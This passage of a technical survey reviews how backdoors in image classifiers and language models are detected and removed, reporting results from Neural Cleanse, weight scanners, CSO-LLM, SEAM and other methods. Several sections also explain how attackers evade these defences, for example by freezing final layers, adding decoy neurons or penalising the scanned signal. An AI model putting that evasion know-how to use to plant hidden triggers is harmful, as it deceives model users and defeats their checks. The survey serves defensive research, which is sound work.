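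The 2018 paper also gives a condition under which the method is reliable. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, some cutoff score must have less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

Suppose a trigger shifts the features by 10 units in a direction where clean features have a standard deviation of 1. With 5% of the class poisoned, the variance in that direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75. If the features vary less than this in every other direction, v points along the shift. Poisoned examples then lie about 9.5 units from the average along v, and most clean ones lie within 2 or 3. But if the clean images also differ in brightness, with a standard deviation of 3, the variance in the brightness direction is 9. In that case v points along brightness, and the scores don't separate poisoned examples from clean ones.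 Poisoning 10% of the class would raise the variance along the shift to 10, and v would point along the shift again, so an attacker who needs few poisoned examples is harder to detect.

### When the features do not separate

A network can learn a backdoor without learning different features for poisoned examples and real images of the target class. The last layer only has to put poisoned examples on the target class's side of the boundary, and it would do so even if the two groups had identical features. Guo and colleagues report that the groups cannot be separated well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

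The network's design also affects whether poisoned images separate from clean ones. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plots the features of several backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the image, the poisoned images formed a separate group in a ResNet-18 but mixed with the clean ones in a GoogLeNet.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed an attack, Adaptive-patch, to remove the separation between the features of clean and poisoned images. It partitions the trigger patch to generate varied triggers, which keeps those features close together, according to Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. Activation clustering and spectral signatures need that separation to detect a backdoor. Two scanners built by teams led by Yinbo Yu examine the end of the network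 instead, and each still detected all 44 Adaptive-patch backdoors in its test.

Activation clustering also fails on natural Trojans. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contained images with a natural trigger. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher. The method assumes that poisoned training examples form a second group, but the training data here contain none.

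### Searching for the smallest trigger

A defender who has only the finished model and some clean images can try trigger inversion. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse (2019), assumes that a small patch can move any image into a backdoored network's target class, while moving images into other classes requires a much larger change.

The search describes a patch by a pattern q and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the pattern replaces the original, so the altered image is

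x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·q.

For each class t, Neural Cleanse adjusts m and q by gradient descent to minimise

average of −log p_t(x′) over clean images + λ × (sum of the entries of m).

The first term makes the patch work and the second keeps it small. The defender gets one trigger size per class and checks whether any is unusually small.

Suppose the sizes for a ten-class network are 90, 94, 96, 98, 100, 100, 102, 104, 108 and 20. Their median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 79, and the median distance is 4. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives 5.9. The last class scores 79 / 5.9, or about 13, far above the usual threshold of 2. The next-highest score is about 1.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 3, because its extreme value inflates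 the standard deviation.

The outlier test works only if most classes are unaffected. If every class is a target, all ten sizes may be small, so none would stand out. The search also looks for one patch that works on images from every class, so it may miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs.

Xiang and colleagues dropped some of these assumptions. For each source class s and target class t, they looked for the smallest change v that, when added to every image from s, makes the network classify at least a chosen share π of them as t. Their method does not fix the change's shape or location, and it works whether the attacker poisoned one source class or all of them. In a clean network, a single change that moves a whole class must be much larger than the change needed for one image, so an exceptionally small v suggests a backdoor. Some classes are easy to confuse even without a backdoor,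 and the statistical test allows for this to avoid false alarms. The method requires K(K − 1) searches for K classes, or 90 for ten. Xiang and colleagues designed it for triggers too faint for people to see, not for objects such as sunglasses.

Yu, Fang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers:

| Networks trained on | Backdoors detected | Clean networks flagged | Time per network |
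|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 100% | 0% | 4 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 53% | 18% | 6 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 54% | 13% | 73 minutes |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 70% | 16% | over 24 hours |

The same results list an overall detection rate of 45%, which must be an error because it is lower than the rate for every dataset. The MNIST networks all had simple patch triggers, the kind Neural Cleanse was built for. The other networks included some with warped images, blended patterns and triggers that differ from image to image, and the method mostly failed on these.

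### Classifiers trained on other models

A defender can train many clean and backdoored models, then train a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell them apart. This avoids having to decide in advance what a backdoor looks like. One such method, Universal Litmus Patterns, runs a set of test patterns through each model. Another summarises the topology of each network. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that both need more than 1,000 models. Both methods also assume that the suspect model resembles those used to train the meta-classifier, which may not be true if the attacker uses a new kind of trigger.

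Berta and colleagues studied semantic backdoors, which test this assumption. The attacker adds images unrelated to the task to the training data and gives them all one existing label. For example, a classifier of dog breeds could learn to label any photograph of a certain building as a poodle. The trigger is then a natural out-of-distribution input, and the poisoned images need not share any pattern. A clean classifier would also give the building some label, so the defender has to determine whether an attacker planted the label.

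In their scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training service and checks whether the service added a backdoor. The authority knows the training data and the training recipe. It trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some poisoned, and gives the delivered model the score

s = median distance from the authority's clean models.

The authority flags the model if s is above a threshold, which it chooses to maximise the share of its own poisoned models it detects plus the share of its clean models it accepts. In the most reliable version, the authority asks the service to use adversarial training and measures distance by how the models respond to artificial images. It generates these images from the delivered model and pushes them as far as possible from clean ones, hoping to approximate the backdoor inputs.

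This method often separated clean and poisoned models completely and did better than the general-purpose detectors tested. But it requires knowing the exact data and recipe, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't know.

### Scanning the end of the network

Two scanners from 2026 examine only the last part of an image classifier, which takes milliseconds. The reasoning starts from the gradient. For a triggered example with last-layer features φ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target class's weight vector w_t is

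(p_t − 1)·φ.

Since p_t is below 1, each training step on a triggered example adds a positive multiple of φ to w_t. This moves w_t towards the trigger's features and can make it unusually long or otherwise unlike the other classes' vectors. In some networks the class's added constant grows instead.

DFBScanner, a weight-analysis method by Yu, Fang and colleagues, computes up to 62 statistics from each class's last-layer weights and constants, such as their average and length, and compares the resulting profile with that of clean networks. HTell, by Yu, Yin and colleagues, feeds random feature vectors into the last part of the network and checks whether one class receives unusually high probability. MM-BD and TRODO also look for unusual confidence, but they must search for inputs that produce it.

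In its largest test, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones, taking about 1 millisecond per network. HTell detected 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per network.

Both scanners need example networks for calibration, so they share some of the weakness of meta-classifiers. DFBScanner used 864 backdoored networks and 160 clean ones. When its developers calibrated it without half of the attacks for each type of network, it still detected at least 88% of backdoors on every dataset. Most of the test networks had strong backdoors, made by poisoning 10% of the training data. In a smaller test with patch triggers and 1% of the training data poisoned, HTell detected 43 of 48 backdoors.

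An attacker who controls training can evade both scanners by starting with a clean network, freezing its last layer or layers, and training the rest on poisoned data. The frozen part contains no sign of the backdoor because its weights never changed.

| Scanner and networks | Detected, ordinary attacks | Detected, frozen end | Change in clean accuracy | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
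| DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 11.7% | −2.7 points | −9.4 points |
| DFBScanner, traffic signs | 98.4% | 2.5% | −2.3 points | −7.9 points |
| HTell, CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 10.7% | −0.2 points | +0.5 points |
| HTell, traffic signs | 99.3% | 5.0% | −0.9 points | +0.5 points |

The attack had some drawback for the attacker in the DFBScanner test but almost none in the HTell test, so a defender cannot rely on that drawback to deter attackers. Moving HTell's probes one block earlier in the network raised detection to 92% and 89%. An attacker who expected this could try freezing that block too, but the researchers did not test this.

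### Checking inputs as they arrive

A defender can also leave the model alone and inspect each input during use. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends the incoming image with several clean images and runs the blends through the network. Blending a dog with a truck, for example, should produce an uncertain prediction or one that changes from blend to blend. If the incoming image contains a trigger that survives the blending, the network keeps predicting the attacker's target class.

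STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

averaged over the blends, and flags the input if the average is too low. With ten classes, a blend with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three of them has an entropy of 1.57 bits. If the target class has 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits. SCALE-UP, a related method, multiplies the pixel values instead of blending images and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

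An OOD detector based on confidence rejects inputs with uncertain predictions, while STRIP rejects inputs whose predictions stay too certain when they are blended with other images. However, a blend of two photographs is an unfamiliar image, and ordinary networks are often confident on unfamiliar images, so a clean input could also produce low entropy. Yu, Fang and colleagues note that defences of this type often struggle to distinguish a trigger's effect from errors caused by the model's own uncertainty.

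The method also assumes that the trigger works on any image. Guo and colleagues describe source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images of one class. Blending in other images weakens the features of that class, so the backdoor may stop working on the blended images and the predictions may become as uncertain as those for a clean input, even though the trigger would still work on the original image.

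ONION applies a similar check to text by looking for words that make a passage less predictable. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on two triggers. ONION detected the meaningless string "mb" but missed the phrase "Tell me seriously", which could appear in an ordinary request.

### Why triggers are harder to find in text

Trigger inversion on an image can follow the gradient by changing every pixel slightly, but text consists of separate tokens that can't be adjusted in small steps. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, too many to try one by one.

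A second obstacle is that ordinary words also influence a model's output. "Magnificent", for example, pushes a model towards calling a review positive, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Li and colleagues showed this with Flan-T5-small, a small language model trained to judge film reviews. They poisoned the training data so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made the model label negative reviews positive, and the trigger worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly they pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th. The complete trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token candidates.

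The largest margins in the clean and poisoned models were almost the same, so a large margin is poor evidence of a backdoor in such a model. MM-BD does rely on large margins for images.

Scanning is also harder for models that generate text, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. A scanner cannot test every possible target, as it can when a model has only ten image classes.

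### Discounting ordinary words

Li and colleagues dealt with ordinary words by penalising candidates that act like them. For a candidate trigger z and target class t, their method, CSO-LLM, minimises

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ·C_t(z).

M_t(z) is the average probability of the correct class minus that of t when z follows an input from a class other than t, so it is low when z works as a trigger. C_t(z) is the average cosine similarity between the change that z causes in the model's internal features and the change from an example of the original class to a real example of t. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes have the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

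"Effective" moves a negative review towards the features of real positive reviews, so its penalty is high. "Seriously" changes the answer by a different route. With λ = 50, their scores are

0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 for "Effective", and
0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 for "seriously".

This moves "seriously" from 830th place to second. CSO-LLM builds longer triggers by keeping the 20 best candidates and trying to extend each one, until the score stops improving by at least 5%. A faster version searches over the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but it cannot identify the trigger's tokens.

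The tests covered two sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The results for the largest model, trained to sort questions into seven topics, were:

| Method | "Tell me seriously" detected | "mb" detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, search over tokens | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous search | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
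| Same token search without the penalty | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS, an earlier trigger search | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class. The token search recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the phrase triggers. It takes about 23 hours for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version. It skips tokens from non-English scripts, on the assumption that an attacker would avoid them as too conspicuous, and it works only for models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers.

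An attacker can exploit the scanner's penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM still detected the trigger "magnificent", but neither version detected any of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". However, other positive words, such as "excellent", also activated the backdoor a median of 42% of the time, so a user might discover it by accident. ONION also removed both trigger words, but reduced clean accuracy by 4%.

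### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model. The defender needs the trusted base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, and one more for reference.

Let ΔW be the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted reference. Let x_k be the input that this matrix receives for token k, measured on the base model. For each token, the method computes

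σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x_k‖,

averaged over a few matrices in the same layer. This is large if fine-tuning strongly changed the layer's response to that token. Fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever the task, however, and the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its usual score,

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in comparisons between clean models. It takes each token's highest z over several early layers and reports the top one.

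Khilar's backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first, in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained similar phrases with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual prefix. After fixing the procedure, Khilar tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14.

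A simpler version only detects whether a backdoor is present. It wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the clean models and still detected every backdoor in that test.

Freezing the first six layers of the model did not reliably hide the trigger, as the method still found it in 12 of 14 cases. Two stronger attacks defeated it. In the first, the attacker froze the first 13 layers, beyond the range the method scans, and filled them with random changes of a normal size. The method found none of eight triggers, and all eight backdoors still worked fully. In the second, the attacker added a penalty to the training loss,

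λ × (sum of ‖ΔW·x_trigger‖² over the scanned layers),

which suppresses the very signal the method reads. It then failed on both models tested at all four penalty strengths, with no loss of clean accuracy or attack success. The trigger still ranked first at some individual layer in each of these models, so a longer list of candidates might recover it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

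The experiments used one artificial task, included the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, and tested no model above about half a billion parameters. Model size may greatly affect detection. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Making the model leak its trigger

Microsoft's scanner runs the suspect model and tries to make it repeat its poisoned training data. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper describing the scanner, reports that backdoored models tend to memorise this data and often leak complete examples, including the trigger and the planted response.

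Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with the special markers that structure its chats, collects the output and picks out suspicious pieces of text. It then scores each piece by how much it acts like a trigger. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens usually attend mainly to one another, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random if the planted response is fixed. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string. It needs no gradients, extra training or knowledge of the planted behaviour.

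The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The lack of false positives is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, where the output varies.

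Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner requires access to the model's weights and may miss some kinds of backdoor. An attacker could also make the search harder by training the model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

The memorisation assumption is weaker for triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it. This is evidence that such a backdoor rarely shows up in unprompted samples, but it is not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses chat markers and many sampling settings.

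Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the planted behaviour, which is a large advantage. To find triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, they searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

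Some triggers may also work mostly through a model's normal components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied triggers that make models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters switch languages. Some of the attention heads that respond to the trigger also handle ordinary text in French or German. A detector that looks for unusual components could miss a backdoor that reuses normal ones. However, a harmless language switch may be easier to fit into existing components than an attack.

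*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection methods on a common benchmark, which includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Detecting the poisoning may be enough to reject a downloaded model, but the defender still would not know which inputs to block.

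## Laboratory tests of backdoor removal

Someone who finds a backdoor can throw the model away, but replacing it may be expensive. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared the options of a defender who has only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. A new network trained on that data was 71.8% accurate, while a repaired version of a backdoored network was 91.4% accurate. Some repairs need no evidence of a backdoor, so a defender can also use them on a model they only suspect. Reese and colleagues explain that IARPA's research programme added repair to its goals in 2022 so that organisations could use a model even after someone had tampered with it.

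In the tests below, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after each repair. The defender usually had only the model and some clean data.

### Pruning idle neurons

Gu and colleagues found that triggers activate neurons that stay idle on clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried removing these neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls by a set amount. With that limit set at about 4%, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition and from 98% to 35% on road signs.

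An attacker who expects pruning can defeat it. The attacker trains a clean network, removes the idle neurons and trains the backdoor into those that remain. They then restore the idle neurons as decoys, with lower biases so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In a face recognition test, pruning disabled the backdoor only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

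Fine-tuning, which means training a little further on clean data, has a different weakness. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every clean input gets no gradient, so fine-tuning leaves its weights as they were. Fine-pruning does both steps in turn. Pruning removes the idle neurons, and fine-tuning changes any backdoor that shares neurons with the ordinary task. The attack success rates were:

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
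|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs, with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the road-sign attack, which makes it harder to stop than an attack with one target class.

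The customer in this scenario had supplied the training data and so had plenty of clean examples. Later tests with less data gave worse results. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested fine-pruning with 5% of the training data and found that attacks still succeeded 67% of the time, averaged over six attacks. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) used only 1% and found an average success rate of 21% after fine-pruning. The amount of data cannot explain why the second result was better. Li, Lyu and colleagues used a network with few neurons in its last convolutional layer, and suspected that many of them served both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

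### Pruning sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang looked for backdoor neurons by altering the network instead of its inputs. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing values between −ε and ε that made the network as inaccurate as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one at the same ε. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although none contained the trigger.

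Their repair method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It minimises

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L(m, δ, ξ),

where L(m) is the average loss on clean images with the masks applied and L(m, δ, ξ) is the loss when the neurons are also disturbed. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so there are far fewer numbers to fit than in fine-tuning. Wu and Wang used 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Over six attacks, the averages were:

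| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Poor settings can weaken the repair without any visible sign. Against a blended pattern with ε = 0.4, searching for the worst disturbance in ten steps instead of one raised the attack success rate after repair from 0.5% to 31.3%. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with ten steps, so a defender without the trigger would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Wu and Wang suggest choosing settings on a network with a known backdoor, and the values they chose this way also worked against other attacks.

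A defender who has some triggered examples can remove a backdoor by deleting individual connections. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, did this for a small network that detects malicious traffic. The trigger was a value in the packets' time-to-live field. Their method traces active paths, which are chains of weights that run from an input to the output through units that are switched on. It compares the paths that triggered and clean traffic use most often, then deletes the connections on the trigger paths between the input and the first hidden layer. They report that this eliminated the backdoor without retraining the network or worsening its results on normal traffic. The method requires data that contain the trigger, but 1% of the samples was enough in their experiments.

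### Learning from a fine-tuned teacher

Li, Lyu and colleagues used two copies of the backdoored network. They fine-tuned one on clean data to make a teacher, then trained the other, the student, to imitate it. The student copies the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer is most active. The value of the map at each position is the sum of the squared activations there. For each clean image x with label y, the student minimises

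−log p_y(x) + β · Σ ‖A_T − A_S‖,

where A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's maps, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over several layers.

With 5% of the training data, this attention distillation cut the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 7.2% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 37.4%, so the student apparently had a weaker backdoor than its fine-tuned teacher. However, Li, Lyu and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, and a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do that.

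The method did less well in later tests. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. After repair, the attacks still succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, and the worst succeeded 58.7% of the time. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also judged the remaining success rate too high. They proposed copying the relations between attention maps as well as the maps themselves, and reported better results against six attacks.

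### Unlearning a reconstructed trigger

If trigger inversion has produced a working copy of the trigger, the defender can add it to clean images and train the network on them with their correct labels. This teaches the network to ignore the real trigger if the copy is close enough to it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this repair with triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse. To measure fidelity, they subtracted the remaining attack success rate from clean accuracy after repair, then divided the result by clean accuracy before repair. Fidelity was between 96% and 100% on traffic signs. On MNIST, with reflections as triggers, it was negative for two of four networks, which means the trigger still worked more often than the network classified clean digits correctly. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, but a reflection can cover the whole image.

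### Forgetting both tasks and relearning one

Zhu and colleagues' own method, SEAM, does not need the trigger. It starts from the observation that an accurate network already has a low loss on clean images, so fine-tuning on them hardly moves its weights. SEAM first makes the loss large by giving wrong labels:

1. **Forgetting.** The defender takes about 0.1% as many clean images as the original training set had, gives each a random wrong label and trains on them. New wrong labels are drawn on each pass. With ten classes, this stops when accuracy falls below 20%.
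2. **Recovery.** The defender trains the network on correctly labelled clean images, typically 10% of the original amount, until its accuracy returns.

The forgetting step mostly changes the layers near the output. The early layers keep their general features, so the network quickly relearns the ordinary task. Nothing in the clean images trains the network to respond to the trigger again.

Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on 24 networks, covering three image datasets, four network designs and two attacks. SEAM cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to at most 3.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10 networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell by about 1 point, which may be acceptable for a precaution. SEAM's advantage was largest when clean data were scarce. On TrojAI networks, with clean data equal to about 0.1% of the training set, its average fidelity was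 88% to 93%, compared with 63% to 73% for fine-pruning and 53% to 67% for trigger unlearning.

Other backdoors were harder to suppress. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data for recovery, the attack success rates across four network designs were:

| Type of backdoor | Before SEAM | After SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled poison | 88–100% | 7–9% |
| Poison designed to have the same features as clean images | 98–99% | 22–23% |
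| Natural Trojan | 72–85% | 43–60% |

The natural Trojans came from ordinary training data, so relearning from the same data may have partly restored them. When Zhu and colleagues used images from outside the training set for recovery, the success rate fell further, to between 29% and 34%.

SEAM also depends on clean recovery data. In a set of 5,000 recovery images, one image containing the trigger lowered average fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and 50 lowered it to 65%. The method does not transfer easily to every kind of classifier. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) had to adapt it for a botnet detector with only two classes, and tested it only on a neural network because there is no well-defined way to fine-tune models such as random forests.

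### Isolating poisoned examples during training

A defender who trains the model can try to stop the backdoor from forming. Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in every case. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two passes through the data.

Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work well. Some poisoned examples still have a high loss early on, and many clean ones have a low loss later. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it replaces the loss ℓ on each example with

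sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ.

Training lowers an example's loss as usual when it is above 0.5 and raises it when it is below 0.5. At a loss of 0.5, the network gives the example's label a probability of 0.61. Clean examples tend to stay near this loss, but the network learns the trigger so quickly that the loss on poisoned examples falls well below it.

The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, training raises the loss on this 1% and lowers it on the rest. The rest still include most of the poisoned examples, but raising the loss on this small sample is often enough to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

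Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method had an average attack success rate of 7.7%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. It needs no separate clean data, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points when the training set was not poisoned. Some attacks succeeded more often than average, including one whose trigger combined features from ordinary classes, which succeeded 29.8% of the time. With half the training data poisoned, four attacks had success rates between 5% and 27%, but at 70% poisoning two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time.

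The opposite case, in which very few images are poisoned, is probably more realistic. Li, Koren and colleagues note that some attacks work with 50 or 100 poisoned images. If one per cent of CIFAR-10 is set aside, which is 500 images, most of those images would then be clean.

### Correcting features at run time

Repair before deployment does not help an operator who cannot retrain a model already in use. Capping activations does not change the weights, but it still has to be fitted to the network beforehand. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that corrects the features of each suspicious input as it passes through the network. The method aims to recover the right answer instead of rejecting the input, since a vehicle, for example, cannot ignore a road sign that has a suspicious sticker on it.

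FIRE assumes that, at some layer, the trigger shifts the features of every image in roughly the same direction. If b is the average shift and h is the feature vector of a triggered image, the corrected vector is

h′ = h − b.

The rest of the network then processes h′ as usual. Ahlers and colleagues first tested the assumption by estimating b from 100 images with and without a known trigger. They tried seven attacks on three combinations of network and dataset. In 10 of the 21 cases, correcting at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images within 1 point of clean accuracy. The best layer varied with the attack. Simple patches could be corrected early in the network, but triggers that differ from image to image could be corrected only near the end.

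In use, the defender does not know the trigger, and a separate detector has to flag suspicious inputs. FIRE estimates the shift as

b = ½(average flagged − average clean) + ½(average flagged − average altered),

where each term is an average feature vector and "altered" means blurred, recoloured copies of the flagged images. The second half relies on triggers being more fragile than real objects. FIRE tries the layers in order and returns the first answer that differs from the network's original one.

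The estimate is poor at first because, for the first flagged image, the formula makes h′ the midpoint between the average clean image's features and the altered copy's features, which loses much of the image's own content. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 22.6% on the first triggered image to 86.2% on the tenth, compared with 91.9% on clean images. By the tenth image, FIRE was more accurate than ZIP, a method that cleans images with a diffusion model, in all 21 cases. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds or more.

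Even so, accuracy on the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89%, and in three cases it was lower than on the first. Shrinking and padding the image, a much simpler defence, beat FIRE in two cases. When 20% of the inputs flagged by the detector were false alarms, average accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell from 72.8% to 68.5%. These figures exclude errors on the wrongly flagged images, where FIRE could replace a correct label with a wrong one by returning the first changed answer.

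### Backdoors that return

A repair can bring the attack success rate to zero while leaving much of the backdoor in place. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the target class's by 8 on every image, and the trigger originally raises the target's logit by 12, so the target wins by 4. If a repair halves the network's response to the trigger, the true class wins by 2 and the attack never succeeds. But if the response grows in proportion to the trigger's strength, a trigger twice as strong will work every time. A small amount of retraining could also close that gap of 2.

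*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) measured traces of backdoors in repaired models, then searched for altered triggers that would reactivate them. This raised attack success rates on image classifiers and on models trained on several types of data. The paper included versions of the attack for attackers who can see the model's weights and for those who cannot. The attacks were less effective when the defender added noise to each query.

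*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) tests repaired models by retraining them slightly to see whether the backdoor returns. It also describes an attack that reactivates the backdoor using only queries to the repaired model. Retraining is a realistic risk because people often fine-tune a repaired model for their own task.

Such experiments need a clean network for comparison, because a search for an altered trigger might find an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and retraining on triggered images might plant a new backdoor rather than revive the old one. Zhu and colleagues could revive an effective backdoor after SEAM only by poisoning more than 4% of the fine-tuning data. Li, Koren and colleagues found that four of six attacks reached nearly 100% success with just 0.5% of the data poisoned when training from scratch. The two kinds of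 training differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 4% figure alone is weak evidence that the old backdoor made the new attack easier. Zhu and colleagues do say that SEAM disables backdoors but leaves some traces, since the early layers stay largely the same.

Defenders in practice do not have the trigger, so they have even less information than these researchers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg could not rule out that an attacker might choose starting weights that let the backdoor survive fine-pruning. Adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-pruning would erase any backdoor, but in the limit this amounts to training a new network.

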